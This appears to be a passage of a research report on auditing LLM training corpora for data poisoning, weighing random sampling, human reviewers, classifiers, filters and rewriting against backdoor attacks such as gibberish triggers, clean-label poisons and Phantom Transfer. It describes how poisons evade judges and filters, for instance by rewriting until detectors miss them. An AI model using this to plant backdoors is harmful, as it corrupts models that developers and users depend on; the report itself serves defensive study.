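With a uniform random sample, an attacker cannot lower the chance of detection by choosing where to place the poisons. Each document is equally likely to be selected, so the detection probability is the same whether the 250 poisons sit on one website or on 250. This holds only when the auditor draws documents individually rather than in groups.

Corpus builders store their text in thousands of large files, and opening a few whole files is much easier than picking single documents out of all of them. Suppose the 260 million documents fill 10,000 files in order of website, and all 250 poisons come from one site whose pages sit in one file. An auditor who reads 120 random files in full covers 3.1 million documents, or 1.2% of the corpus, as before, but has only a 1.2% chance of opening the file with the poisons. Shuffling the documents before dividing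 them into files would bring the chance of finding a poison back to about 95%. An auditor who knows where poisons are likely to come from can do better than a uniform draw by sampling some sources more heavily, but an arbitrary choice of files loses the protection of randomness without making poisons easier to find.

### Finding one poison and removing them all

The 95% in the table is the chance of finding at least one poisoned document. An auditor who reads a share f of the corpus finds, on average, the same share of the poisoned documents. At 1.2%, the auditor would find about three of the 250 and miss the rest.

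To weaken the attack by reading alone, the auditor would have to remove enough poisoned documents to make it fail. The gibberish backdoor, for example, failed with 100. Cutting 250 to 100 on average means reading 60% of the corpus, or 156 million documents, which would take one reader about 1,300 years. For a 95% chance of removing all 250, the auditor could leave only about 53,000 of the 260 million documents unread.

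A random sample is therefore useful against rare poisons mainly for showing that they are present. Once the auditor finds one poisoned example, they can search the rest of the corpus for its distinctive features, which takes far less work than reading it all.

### Where sampling works

Fine-tuning sets are smaller, so finding a poisoned example takes fewer reads. Finding one of 250 poisons among 100,000 examples takes about 1,190 reads, or 20 hours. For 750 poisons, the smallest number at which any run in *SilentCall* might have succeeded, it takes about 400. But an attacker may need fewer poisons. Souly and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, and finding one of those among 100,000 examples takes between 3,300 and 5,800 reads. Among 1,000 examples it takes between 32 and 57, which one person could read in an hour.

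The advantage shrinks as fine-tuning sets grow. The Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on about 2.27 million supervised examples, and finding one of 250 poisons among them would take 27,000 reads, or 450 hours. If the attacker used 90 poisons, it would take about 74,000 reads. A developer could still afford either. Post-training examples deserve closer reading than web pages because each one makes up a much larger share of the data at its stage.

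Sampling also works for common faults. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the Chinese text in 11 open corpora was pollution, which they defined as adult content, online gambling, gaming and video promotion, and odd phrases out of context. They train a tokeniser on a small sample of a corpus rather than reading its documents. The tokeniser builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together, so stock phrases from spam pages end up as single entries. A language model sorts the entries into categories with the help of web search results, and the researchers add up how often each category occurs. The resulting percentages cover entries of at least three Chinese characters, so they are not shares of documents.

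Pollution ranged from 0.50% in WuDao to 83.38% in OSCAR, with mC4 at 25.41%. The team also sampled 1% of the Chinese text in six yearly Common Crawl archives and found pollution of 34.83% in 2024 and 79.52% in 2026. The samples from the 11 open corpora covered 0.19% to 2.03% of the text, except for mC4, where the Chinese portion was small and the team used 14%.

The researchers checked the method by comparing samples of different sizes with a run on the full text. A 0.25% sample was 148 times faster to process, and its estimates for the pollution categories had a relative error of 4.25%, too small to make a corpus like OSCAR look clean. The low estimates are less reliable because the model that sorted the entries was wrong 2.68% of the time on test data. When the researchers scrambled that share of the labels, the 2021 Common Crawl estimate rose from 35.35% to 36.89%. The same error rate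 would add nearly 2.7 points to a corpus at 0.50%, several times the amount of pollution reported. The audit can separate heavily polluted corpora from fairly clean ones, but it can't reliably rank the cleanest.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues read the beginning of each corpus, which was 22 times faster than drawing documents at random. In one comparison, the two approaches gave nearly the same estimates. This is a reasonable shortcut for pollution spread throughout a corpus, but it would be a poor one for 250 documents clustered near the end.

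This method would be unsuitable for finding poison even if the sample were drawn at random. The 0.25% sample recovered only 76.83% of the vocabulary produced from the full text, and the missing entries were presumably among the rarer ones. A random 0.25% sample of a 260-million-document corpus would contain 650,000 documents and have a 47% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents. If it did, the trigger would appear in perhaps one or two documents, far too few for the tokeniser to turn it into a vocabulary entry.

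## Would a reviewer recognise a poisoned document?

The sample sizes so far assume a reader who recognises every poisoned document. To allow for real readers, let s be the sensitivity, the chance that a checker flags a poison it actually reads. A random draw then produces a flagged poison only if the document is a poison, which has probability K/N, and the checker notices, which has probability s. The detection probability becomes approximately

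1 − exp(−nKs/N),

and the rule of three becomes n ≈ 3N/(Ks).

With 250 poisons among 260 million documents, a reader who recognises every poison needs to read 3.1 million documents. A reader who recognises one poison in ten needs to read 31 million, or 12% of the corpus. At a minute per document, that is a year's work for about 260 people. If the reader cannot recognise any poisons (s = 0), the detection probability is zero however many documents they read.

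Low sensitivity also limits detection even when an auditor reads the whole corpus. The probability of recognising at least one poison is then 1 − (1 − s)^K. With 250 poisons and a sensitivity of 1%, that is 92%, below the usual 95%.

These formulas assume that misses are independent, so each additional poisoned document gives the reader another chance to notice the attack. That is doubtful when one attacker wrote all 250, because a reader who sees nothing wrong with the first will probably see nothing wrong with the others. Suppose an auditor's sensitivity averages 10% because they always recognise one kind of attack in ten and never recognise the rest. Their chance of catching an attack is then at most 10%, even if they read 31 million documents. So s depends mostly on the kind of poison.

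### From gibberish to ordinary prose

Gibberish and odd strings are the easiest poisons to spot. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) compared several text backdoors and found that inserting a trigger into a sentence made the sentence less probable under a language model and added grammatical errors, while poisons that paraphrased the whole text scored much like human writing. Software produced these scores, so they only suggest what a person would notice.

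A person might also notice the gibberish but mistake it for ordinary broken text, which is common in web corpora. A volunteer in the multilingual audit by Kreutzer and colleagues would presumably have labelled a gibberish poison as junk. Sensitivity therefore depends on what the auditor has asked readers to look for.

Some fine-tuning data pair each text with a label, such as "positive" for a film review, and an attacker can attach the wrong one. A reader can catch this by checking the label against the text, without knowing anything about triggers. Clean-label poisons are harder to catch because their content and labels both look correct to a reader. In a user study for *Kallima* (2022), participants found that labels matched the content far more often in clean-label poisons than in mislabelled ones. The evidence of clean-label poisoning is a pattern across many examples, such as a turn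 of phrase that always goes with the same label, rather than a mistake in any single example.

Web pages have no labels for a reviewer to check. A pretraining poison can be a grammatical paragraph that states a false rule as though it were common knowledge, and the agent experiments of Hu and colleagues included poisoned documents in plain prose. To object to such a page, a reviewer must know that the claim is false and then suspect that it is deliberate rather than one of the web's many honest errors. The hardest poison to recognise is text that is accurate and harmless in every sentence but shifts a model through statistical patterns that no reader perceives.

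### What human readers catch

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) measured sensitivity directly, using film reviews labelled positive or negative and ten backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 5% of a classifier's training data. Seven students, all native English speakers, first labelled the sentiment of some of the texts and rated how closely poisoned versions resembled the originals, which also taught them what poisons look like. They then saw pages of 20 reviews, ten of them poisoned, and picked out the ones that seemed wrong.

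The readers caught 78% of the poisons that contained an inserted stock phrase, 64% of those in a biblical style and 46% of those in the style of social media posts. They caught between 24% and 55% of subtler poisons, whose trigger was a single trait of writing style. These subtler attacks still made the classifier give the attacker's label 72% to nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The readers caught plain paraphrasing with no particular style least often, at 6%, but that attack succeeded only 11% of the time because a model also needs some regularity to learn from.

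Some of the older attacks produced reviews whose labels looked wrong. When You and Lowd asked the students for the sentiment of each text, the majority answer matched the label on 93% of unpoisoned reviews, but on only 69% of those with the inserted phrase and 18% of those that an attack had forced into a fixed sentence structure. For the subtler versions, agreement was 93% to 100%, so checking labels would miss nearly all of those reviews.

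The study also casts doubt on using software scores in place of human readers. The inserted phrase scored best on one widely used similarity measure, but the students caught it more often than any other trigger. Claims of stealth that rest only on such scores, including those in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, are weak evidence that human reviewers would miss a poisoned document.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes something closer to a real sampling audit. Three software engineers each read a random sample of 375 examples from each of three sets of training data for code models, all 5% poisoned. They knew what data poisoning was but not what the triggers looked like. The reported percentages imply 15 poisons in each sample. The engineers caught all 45 when the trigger was one fixed snippet of code, and 40 of 45 when the snippet varied according to a template.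 When the trigger was fitted to each program, they caught 2 of 45, and about 97% of the examples they flagged were harmless. They also took nearly three times as long as with the fixed snippet.

The perfect score may not hold when poisons are much rarer. One engineer found the fixed snippet because the same error-handling statement had appeared three times, then found the rest with the editor's search function. If 260 million documents included 250 poisons, a sample of 3.1 million would contain about three, spread across 26 full-time readers, and probably nobody would notice a repetition. Automated detection in the same paper also weakened as poisons became rarer. On one task, a standard detector found 87% of the fixed-snippet poisons when they made up 5% of the data and 46% when they made up 0.5%.

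Two other studies asked participants different questions, so their results don't convert neatly into a sensitivity. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) had three annotators judge whether 40 poisoned and 160 clean examples were written by a human or a machine. They did worst on the clean-label attack. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) had 34 participants try to pick the one text in five that contained a trigger. When the trigger was a topic instead of a particular sentence, they were right less than 20% of the time, worse than random guessing. Those texts were inputs to a finished model, not training documents.

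The table shows how many documents an auditor would need to read for a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 million, if readers caught the same share of poisoned documents in that corpus.

| Poison | Share of poisons in the test | Share that readers caught | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code snippet | 5% | 100% | 3.1 million |
| Code snippet varied by template | 5% | 89% | 3.5 million |
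| Stock phrase in a film review | 50% | 78% | 4.0 million |
| Film review in biblical style | 50% | 64% | 4.9 million |
| Film review with a subtler style trigger | 50% | 24% to 55% | 5.6 to 13 million |
| Code snippet fitted to each program | 5% | 4% | 70 million |

These figures are probably optimistic. None of the studies tested people on poisoned web pages from a pretraining corpus, or on collections where only one document in a million is poisoned. Someone reading their ten-thousandth harmless page has less reason to keep looking than a reader who knows that half the page is poisoned.

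### Text with nothing to see

A sensitivity of 4% is low, but sensitivity may be close to zero for practical purposes against the attack tested in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training text that has no apparent connection to it. In the original work, training on strings of random numbers could make a model fond of owls. The effect nearly vanished when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it came from different families, so it looked impractical as an attack.

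Phantom Transfer used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions for fine-tuning chatbots. A model with a hidden liking for some target wrote short answers to the instructions, and the researchers removed every answer in which their filters found a hint of the target. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The remaining answers looked like ordinary terse help. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the model answered, "A software intermediary."

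They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on these answers. They asked each model 50 variations on a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country, and counted how often it named the target. Models fine-tuned on answers from Gemma 3 with the hidden liking named the target 51% of the time on average. The rate was 0.25% when Gemma 3 wrote the answers without the hidden liking.

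Draganov and colleagues tried several defences on the data before training. Most had a basic version, for a defender who is looking for poison but doesn't know the target or the method, and an informed version, for a defender who knows both. The first defence flagged examples containing words unusually common compared with a reference dataset. In the second, a language model judged each example. The basic judge first read up to 1,000 examples and wrote its own description of anything suspicious, while the informed judge received a full account of the attack. In the third, a model paraphrased every answer. As a control, the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random.

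| Defence | Share of poisons flagged | How often models then named the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% to 5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3% to 5.4% | 53% |
| Model judge, basic | 0.1% to 1.2% | 53% |
| Model judge, informed | 1.4% to 5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | not applicable | 36% |

Each success rate is an average over 16 runs, one for each combination of model and target. Removing examples at random appeared to strengthen the attack by five points, which can only be noise, so the small differences between the filters mean little. Only paraphrasing clearly reduced the success rate, to 36%, which is still more than a hundred times the rate after clean training.

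On a clean version of the dataset, the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, more than the judge flagged in any of the poisoned sets. A sensitivity of 5.8% would still be useful if the judge rarely flagged harmless text. A checker that flags clean and poisoned text at similar rates will eventually flag a poisoned example, as the formula predicts, but its flags don't help the auditor tell poisoned text from clean text.

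The examples the informed judge flagged suggest why it found so few. For the United Kingdom, they included "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid, and an equation for a straight line written in the form usual in British schools. These are correct answers, and removing them barely weakened the attack. The influence seems to come from small preferences spread over thousands of answers. The researchers suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between topics and phrasing, so one model can pass a preference to another. They haven't identified the features responsible. The attack partly survived paraphrasing, which fits this account because a rewritten answer usually keeps the same content.

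The text of poisoned examples does contain some signal. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on actual poisons for all four targets, an advantage no real defender would have. It sorted held-out examples into five classes (clean text and the four targets) with 40% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. After they discarded everything it did not classify as clean, the success rate of the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini fell to zero, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. Four other detectors, which look for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the examples, stopped none of the attacks.

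The test is harder for the judge than an attack prepared without access to it, because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1 mini, to remove suspicious answers when they built the datasets. The model was therefore unlikely to find many more. But an attacker could screen poisons in the same way against any publicly available judge, so this advantage is realistic. The researchers did not formally test human reviewers and report only that the samples looked harmless to them.

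In most of these experiments the whole dataset was poisoned, so even a random sample of one would contain a poisoned example. The difficulty was recognising it as poisoned. The backdoor version, in which a mention of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism, used 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones. Paraphrasing and the informed judge didn't reliably stop this attack either.

The attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number their attack needed stayed nearly constant across dataset sizes. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had about as strong an effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. A few hundred such examples among billions of documents would therefore presumably do nothing. An attacker would need to supply a large part of the dataset, which is plausible for a fine-tuning set bought from one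 contractor but much less so for a web crawl.

### Contributions from the public

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested detection at a lower poisoning rate. They studied companies that fine-tune models on conversations contributed by users. A malicious contributor adds a few records that make the finished model more likely to reveal other users' questions. These records are sensible questions and answers on the right subject, with no trigger phrase. With Qwen2.5-14B and a mathematics dataset, an attacker could recover 2.38% of the training questions almost word for word without the malicious records, and 8.84% with 50 of them.

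To test detection, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 harmless ones. They ran three anomaly detectors on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. These detectors learn what typical text looks like and flag whatever departs from it. The researchers also had a language model judge each complete record, which made ten settings.

Their main score was F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of flagged records that are poisons). A perfect detector scores 1. The best setting scored 0.378, with 38.8% recall and 36.9% precision. Half of the settings found no poisons. One of the others caught 40% of them, but 98% of the records it flagged were harmless.

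The language-model judge caught 4.1% of the poisons. Only 1.7% of the records it flagged were poisons, slightly below the 1.9% that random choice would give. It was told to assess qualities such as relevance, safety and privacy, and the planted records are mostly fine by those standards. The researchers did not test a judge that knew about the attack. That judge might do much better, because the planted records include requests to supply a question instead of answering one, and that form is recognisable once pointed out.

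At this poisoning rate, a random sample of about 150 records has a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned record. To have the same chance of flagging one, a checker with the best detector's recall would need a sample of about 390. A checker with the judge's recall would need about 3,700, which is most of the dataset, and would leave many false flags to sort through.

### Do known backdoors give themselves away?

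A defender could reply that Phantom Transfer is unusual and that most backdoors researchers have studied leave visible marks. The comparison attacks that Draganov and colleagues ran support this. On a dataset whose poisons contained an invented trigger word, the basic word-frequency filter and the basic judge both caught 100% of the poisons without any guidance on what to look for. Their false-positive rates were 0% and 6%, respectively.

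The same defences did well on several less obvious attacks when given information about the attack. In one dataset, harmless-looking facts pointed a model towards the persona of Hitler, and both informed defences caught every poisoned example. In another, about Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught every poisoned example, but the word-frequency filter caught none. Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two attacks that hide a message in ordinary-looking answers to multiple-choice questions. Given a full description of the attack, the judge removed all the poisoned examples and none of the 1,035 harmless ones mixed in with each set.

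A language model can find very subtle poisons when told the method. A defender who didn't know the method caught only one of the comparison attacks, the invented trigger word, and an auditor of a web corpus usually doesn't know the method either. A model that has been told the method is still useful after a warning, or for checking a corpus against published attacks.

The reply is stronger for the rare poisons that worry pretraining teams. A reader looking for poison would very likely notice the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted, so it is fair to assume a sensitivity near 1 for that attack. The poisons that readers and judges missed made up a much larger share of the data, from about 2% in the crowdsourced set to 100% in most of the Phantom Transfer sets. None of these studies shows an attack that is both as rare as one document in a million and as hard to recognise as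 Phantom Transfer.

Rare poisons may look ordinary, however. In the agent experiments of Hu and colleagues, an ordinary-looking file path was a far more effective trigger than a rare string of symbols at the same poisoning rate. A reader would also be more likely to overlook the file path.

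## Can software check every document instead?

A classifier, meaning a program that scores or labels each document it reads, can check an entire corpus, so it won't miss a poisoned document just because the document wasn't sampled. But it will fail to recognize some poisoned documents and flag some harmless ones. The share of harmless documents it flags is called its false-positive rate. When only one document in a million is poisoned, even a seemingly tiny false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real finds.

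### A small error rate on 260 million documents

Suppose a classifier catches all 250 poisons in a corpus of 260 million documents and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 260,000 harmless documents, so about one flag in 1,040 would be correct. At a minute per document, reviewing the flags would take a little over two years of full-time work (4,300 hours) and cost about $130,000 at $30 an hour. The reviewers would also have to recognise each poison after roughly a thousand false alarms.

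Published test results can hide this problem because researchers usually test detectors on data where poisons are common. Attackers can also poison the documents that a chatbot looks up while answering questions, and *RAGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for detecting these poisons. In one test, half of the passages were poisoned. The classifier caught 23% of the poisons, and 85% of the passages it flagged were poisons, which implies a false-positive rate of about 4%. At the same rates, on the corpus of 260 million documents, it would flag 57 poisons and 10.4 million harmless documents, a precision of about 0.0005%.

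Even so, such a classifier would make a sampling audit cheaper. If r is the recall and F the false-positive rate, poisons are about r/F times as common among the flagged documents as in the whole corpus, as long as most flags are false. An auditor who draws documents at random from the flags needs to read about

3FN/(rK)

of them for a 95% chance of reading at least one poison. For the classifier that caught everything, this is about 3,100 documents instead of 3.1 million. For the one in *RAGuard*, it is about 550,000. The saving disappears if F is at least as high as r, as it was for the language-model judge that knew nothing about the Phantom Transfer attack.

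### Discarding the flagged documents

A developer can avoid having people review false alarms by discarding every flagged document unread. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this removes one clean document in a thousand. Developers already discard far more than that. For Olmo 3, rule-based filters alone removed about 85% of the web pages.

The harm from false positives depends on which documents are removed, and false positives are rarely spread evenly across a corpus. A classifier that flags unusual strings would probably remove a disproportionate amount of computer code, chemical names and text in languages with few speakers. Losing 260,000 documents from a corpus of 260 million would hardly affect a model's general ability, but the loss could be serious if most of them concerned one narrow subject.

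With that caveat, a developer who discards flagged documents can accept a false-positive rate of 1% or even 5%, which would be impractical if people had to review the flags. The developer can therefore set the classifier to flag more documents and catch more poisons. Recall matters because it determines how many poisons remain in the corpus.

### What recall buys

A filter with recall r leaves an average of K(1 − r) poisons in a corpus that contains K. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a recall above 60% should defeat an attack that starts with 250. The backdoor may need well over 100, in which case a weaker filter would be enough. Because the number that remain varies by chance, recall would have to be about 65% for a 95% probability that no more than 100 remain, assuming the filter catches or misses each poison independently.

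That calculation assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. One who does can compensate by planting more documents. To leave K poisons in the final corpus, the attacker needs K/(1 − r) before filtering, so the filter multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − r). The multiplier is 2.5 at 60% recall, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Raising recall from 90% to 99% therefore increases the number needed tenfold, as does raising it from zero to 90%. Two filters that each catch 90% of poisons would together catch 99% if the developer discards whatever either one flags and their misses are independent. Discarding only what both flag would reduce recall to 81%.

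An attacker who compensates for a strong filter by adding more documents also becomes easier to notice. The filter flags most of the extra documents, and an auditor can sample the flagged ones. The last column of the table gives the number of flagged documents an auditor would need to read for a 95% chance of reading a poisoned one. It assumes a corpus of 260 million documents, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and an attacker who adds enough documents for 250 to get past the filter.

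| Recall | Poisons left if the attacker places 250 | Poisons needed for 250 to remain | Flagged documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 175 | 357 | 7,200 |
| 60% | 100 | 625 | 2,100 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 | 350 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 | 33 |

At 99% recall, about one flagged document in twelve would be poisoned, and a single reader could find one in an hour. A developer who discards the flagged documents without reading any gives up this easy way to discover that the data was poisoned. The method depends on the reader recognising the poison, so it would fail for poisons that leave no readable trace.

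This arithmetic is weak because recall depends on the attack. An attacker may rewrite the poisons until the filter no longer recognises them, and recall could then fall to almost nothing. Rewriting them takes less effort than placing a hundred times as many. A developer can measure recall only on poisons that are already known.

### What ordinary curation removes

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text ordinary curation removes by accident. Their analysis, HalfLife, covers text that outsiders add to web pages through comment sections. It multiplies the probabilities that a crawled page has comments, that a planted comment survives text extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

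The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with test text averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the replacements. Of the Olmo 3 filters, the rule-based ones passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of what was left, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, for a combined 5.5%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Multiplying the rates for comments, extraction and filtering gives an overall probability of about 0.13% that a page has comments and that test text placed there survives. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

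The 3.4% describes the web, not curation. An attacker can choose pages that have comments, so the relevant figure for a defender is the 4% of test comments that survived both extraction and filtering. In effect, ordinary curation had a recall of 96%, and an attacker would have to post about 25 times as many comments to get the same number through.

But the filters barely distinguish test text from ordinary comments. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with test text, a difference Graf and colleagues consider insignificant. Survival did not improve significantly when they had a language model revise the test text over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a short comment hardly changes the result. The filters remove poisoned and harmless pages at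 nearly the same rate, so they reduce the number of poisons but hardly change their share of the corpus. The reduction still helps if a backdoor depends on the number of poisons, as Souly and colleagues found.

Extraction can also block a poisoning route completely. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text adverts. Most adverts load only after the page runs its scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

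These estimates come from one set of filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. The share of pages open to outsiders is probably below 3.4%, because some sites require an account or block automated posts.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested filters on material from tools that people already use against AI crawlers. One of these tools, Poison Fountain, produces fluent text and code that looks like it works, both with deliberate errors. In August 2026, the researchers collected 2,000 of its responses. Three annotators checked 322 of the usable ones and found a false claim, a misused software function or broken logic in 68%. The researchers then rebuilt four published filtering pipelines and ran the material through them, along with poisons from three published attacks and their clean originals.

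| Material | Filters | Poisoned version that survived | Ordinary version that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web comments (Graf and colleagues) | Olmo 3 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Code with deliberate errors (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | StarCoder2 | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| Technical text with deliberate errors (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | FineWeb | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| The same text | C4 | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| The same text | DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% |

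The clean version of the code is unfiltered source code from GitHub, and the clean version of the technical text is genuine software documentation. For the published attacks, survival differed by at most 6.4 percentage points between poisoned and clean versions. The strangest result came from FineWeb, whose filters removed nearly all the genuine documentation and let through more of the false kind. A rule against pages with too few ordinary words caused most removals of the false text, but it removed a larger share of the real documentation, so its false positives fell on one kind of document.

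Filters that check form catch little content that is wrong but well formed. About 65% of the code that passed the StarCoder2 filters had defects, almost the same share as before filtering. A quality classifier from the DCLM pipeline scored 42.6% of the false text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on the tools' output, so how much harm that output does is unknown.

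Some of this material has already reached a published corpus. Another of the tools generates meaningless text to waste crawlers' time, and Common Crawl captured 36 pages from a site running it in two 2025 crawls. The researchers scanned the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36 pages, which FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence.

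### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. This changes every document instead of deciding which to keep, so it has no false positives in the usual sense, but it may lose information. Graf and colleagues tested its effect on four kinds of poison, each inserted into at least 257 documents that had passed the filters. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

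Nearly all poisons that relied on odd strings disappeared. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. In documents meant to teach a model to comply with harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% and the harmful content in 70%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. If these figures are treated as recall, an attacker would have to place about 80 to 100 times as many documents for the odd strings, 15 times as many for the trigger and only 1.5 times as many for the plain claims. The protection applies only if the developer trains on the rewritten text and leaves out the original.

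Graf and colleagues then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the kind of poison that had survived rewriting best, short exchanges favouring one company over a competitor. Before post-training, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time when poison made up 0.1% of its training tokens and 63.7% at 0.001%, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the gap shrank to about two or three percentage points at every poisoning rate. Smaller models kept more of the bias. Later training may therefore largely remove the poisons that best survive filters and rewriting, at least in models this small.

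### A full scan that worked

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of software finding a few hundred poisons among millions of examples. The researchers studied CLIP, a method that trains a model to match pictures with their captions. They poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from CC3M, a web collection. The lower rate is about 230 pairs, close to the 250 documents that were enough to poison models trained on text.

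The researchers first train a model on the suspect dataset, poisons included. The model turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space, and places similar content close together. For each picture, the researchers draw a random batch of other examples and measure the distance to its nearest neighbours in that batch. They then divide this distance by the same measurement for those neighbours. A high ratio means the picture sits in an emptier region than its neighbours do.

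Poisoned pictures score high because their shared trigger pulls them into a tight cluster far from the clean data. If 0.01% of examples are poisoned, a poisoned example in a random batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one. Its neighbours in the batch are then all clean and distant, so it stands out. Rarity makes poison hard for a reader to find by sampling documents, but it helps this detector. The researchers report that the detector still works at poisoning rates of up to 10%.

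The detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen poison higher than a randomly chosen harmless example, so random guessing gives 50%. For the 0.01% attack whose trigger was a small patch in the corner of each picture, one version of the detector reached 99.86%. Across ten attacks, that version's AUC ranged from 97.1% to 99.96% when the model used ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and from 71.5% to 98.5% when it used a vision transformer, a newer type. Clean-label poisons, whose captions matched the pictures, were the hardest to detect with both networks.

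Harmless pairs are so numerous that, even with an AUC of 99.86%, about 3,200 of them outrank a poisoned pair on average, so a person would have to review thousands of pairs to find 230 poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues instead removed the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retrained the model from scratch. This cut the success rate of most attacks from between 67% and 100% to below 1%, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Removing 1% was enough for the patch attack, and 5% was enough for the others.

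The scan took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two earlier detectors on the same hardware. Training the model that produces the scores takes more compute than the scan, about 100 processor-hours for CC3M and 400 for a collection of 12 million pairs. A developer could scan with a model that takes little compute to train, then train a different model on the cleaned data.

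The researchers also looked through the highest-scoring images by hand and found a problem that, as far as they could tell, nobody had planted. Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset. The researchers recovered a trigger-like pattern from their own model that made it label 92% of test images as the cake. A publicly released model trained on the larger collection had the same weakness, at a rate of 99%.

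The strongest counterevidence comes from *TraceGuard* (2026), which compares filters on 19 combinations of attack and training method. The detector of Huang and colleagues had a mean recall of only 7.4%. TraceGuard's own filter, which checks whether different features of each example make it look similarly suspicious, had a mean recall of 98.4% and never fell below 90%. At the mean recall, an attacker would need about 60 times as many poisons to get the same number past it. The filter also flagged 5.4% of clean examples, which is tolerable for a developer who discards them. The comparison comes from the same paper as the winning filter, and the 7.4% may partly reflect a stricter cut-off than Huang and colleagues used. Still, the gap suggests that a near-perfect score on one set of attacks is weak evidence of how well a filter will do on another.

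Neither result applies directly to language-model pretraining, because both concern multimodal data. On text, Furukawa and Oprea tried anomaly detectors, which also look for unusual examples, and these caught at most 40% of the planted records.

### What a language-model scan would cost

A language model can read each document and judge whether it looks planted, which is closer to what a human reviewer does. A corpus of 260 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens contains 260 billion tokens. At assumed prices of 10 cents to $1 per million tokens, one pass over it would cost roughly $26,000 to $260,000. The Olmo 3 mix has about 5.9 trillion tokens, so one pass at the same prices would cost $590,000 to $5.9 million. The instructions given to the model and its written verdicts would add to these costs.

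In the 2026 Slovak audit by Šuppa and colleagues, the estimated cost of classifying short extracts works out to 0.05 to 0.34 cents per document. At that rate, classifying 260 million documents would cost about $120,000 to $880,000, and classifying the Olmo 3 mix about $1.8 million to $13 million. Reading 3.1 million documents by hand to find a single poison would cost about $1.6 million, which is more than scanning the whole smaller corpus with software. Any laboratory that can train on that corpus can afford to scan it.

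A cheap classifier could reduce the cost further by choosing which documents the language model reads. If it selected 260,000 documents, the model would read only 260 million tokens, which would cost $2,600 even at $10 per million. But any poison the classifier missed would never reach the language model, so the pair's recall can't exceed the classifier's.

How well the model judges documents matters more than the price. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria as their human annotators, but the models agreed poorly with the human labels on which Poison Fountain documents were defective. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves. A model given no description of the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the Phantom Transfer poisons. At that rate, it would remove three of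 an attacker's 250 documents, and the attacker could replace them by adding three more. Developers could do better by telling the model what kind of attack to look for, but then the scan would cover only the attacks they thought of.

### What theory allows

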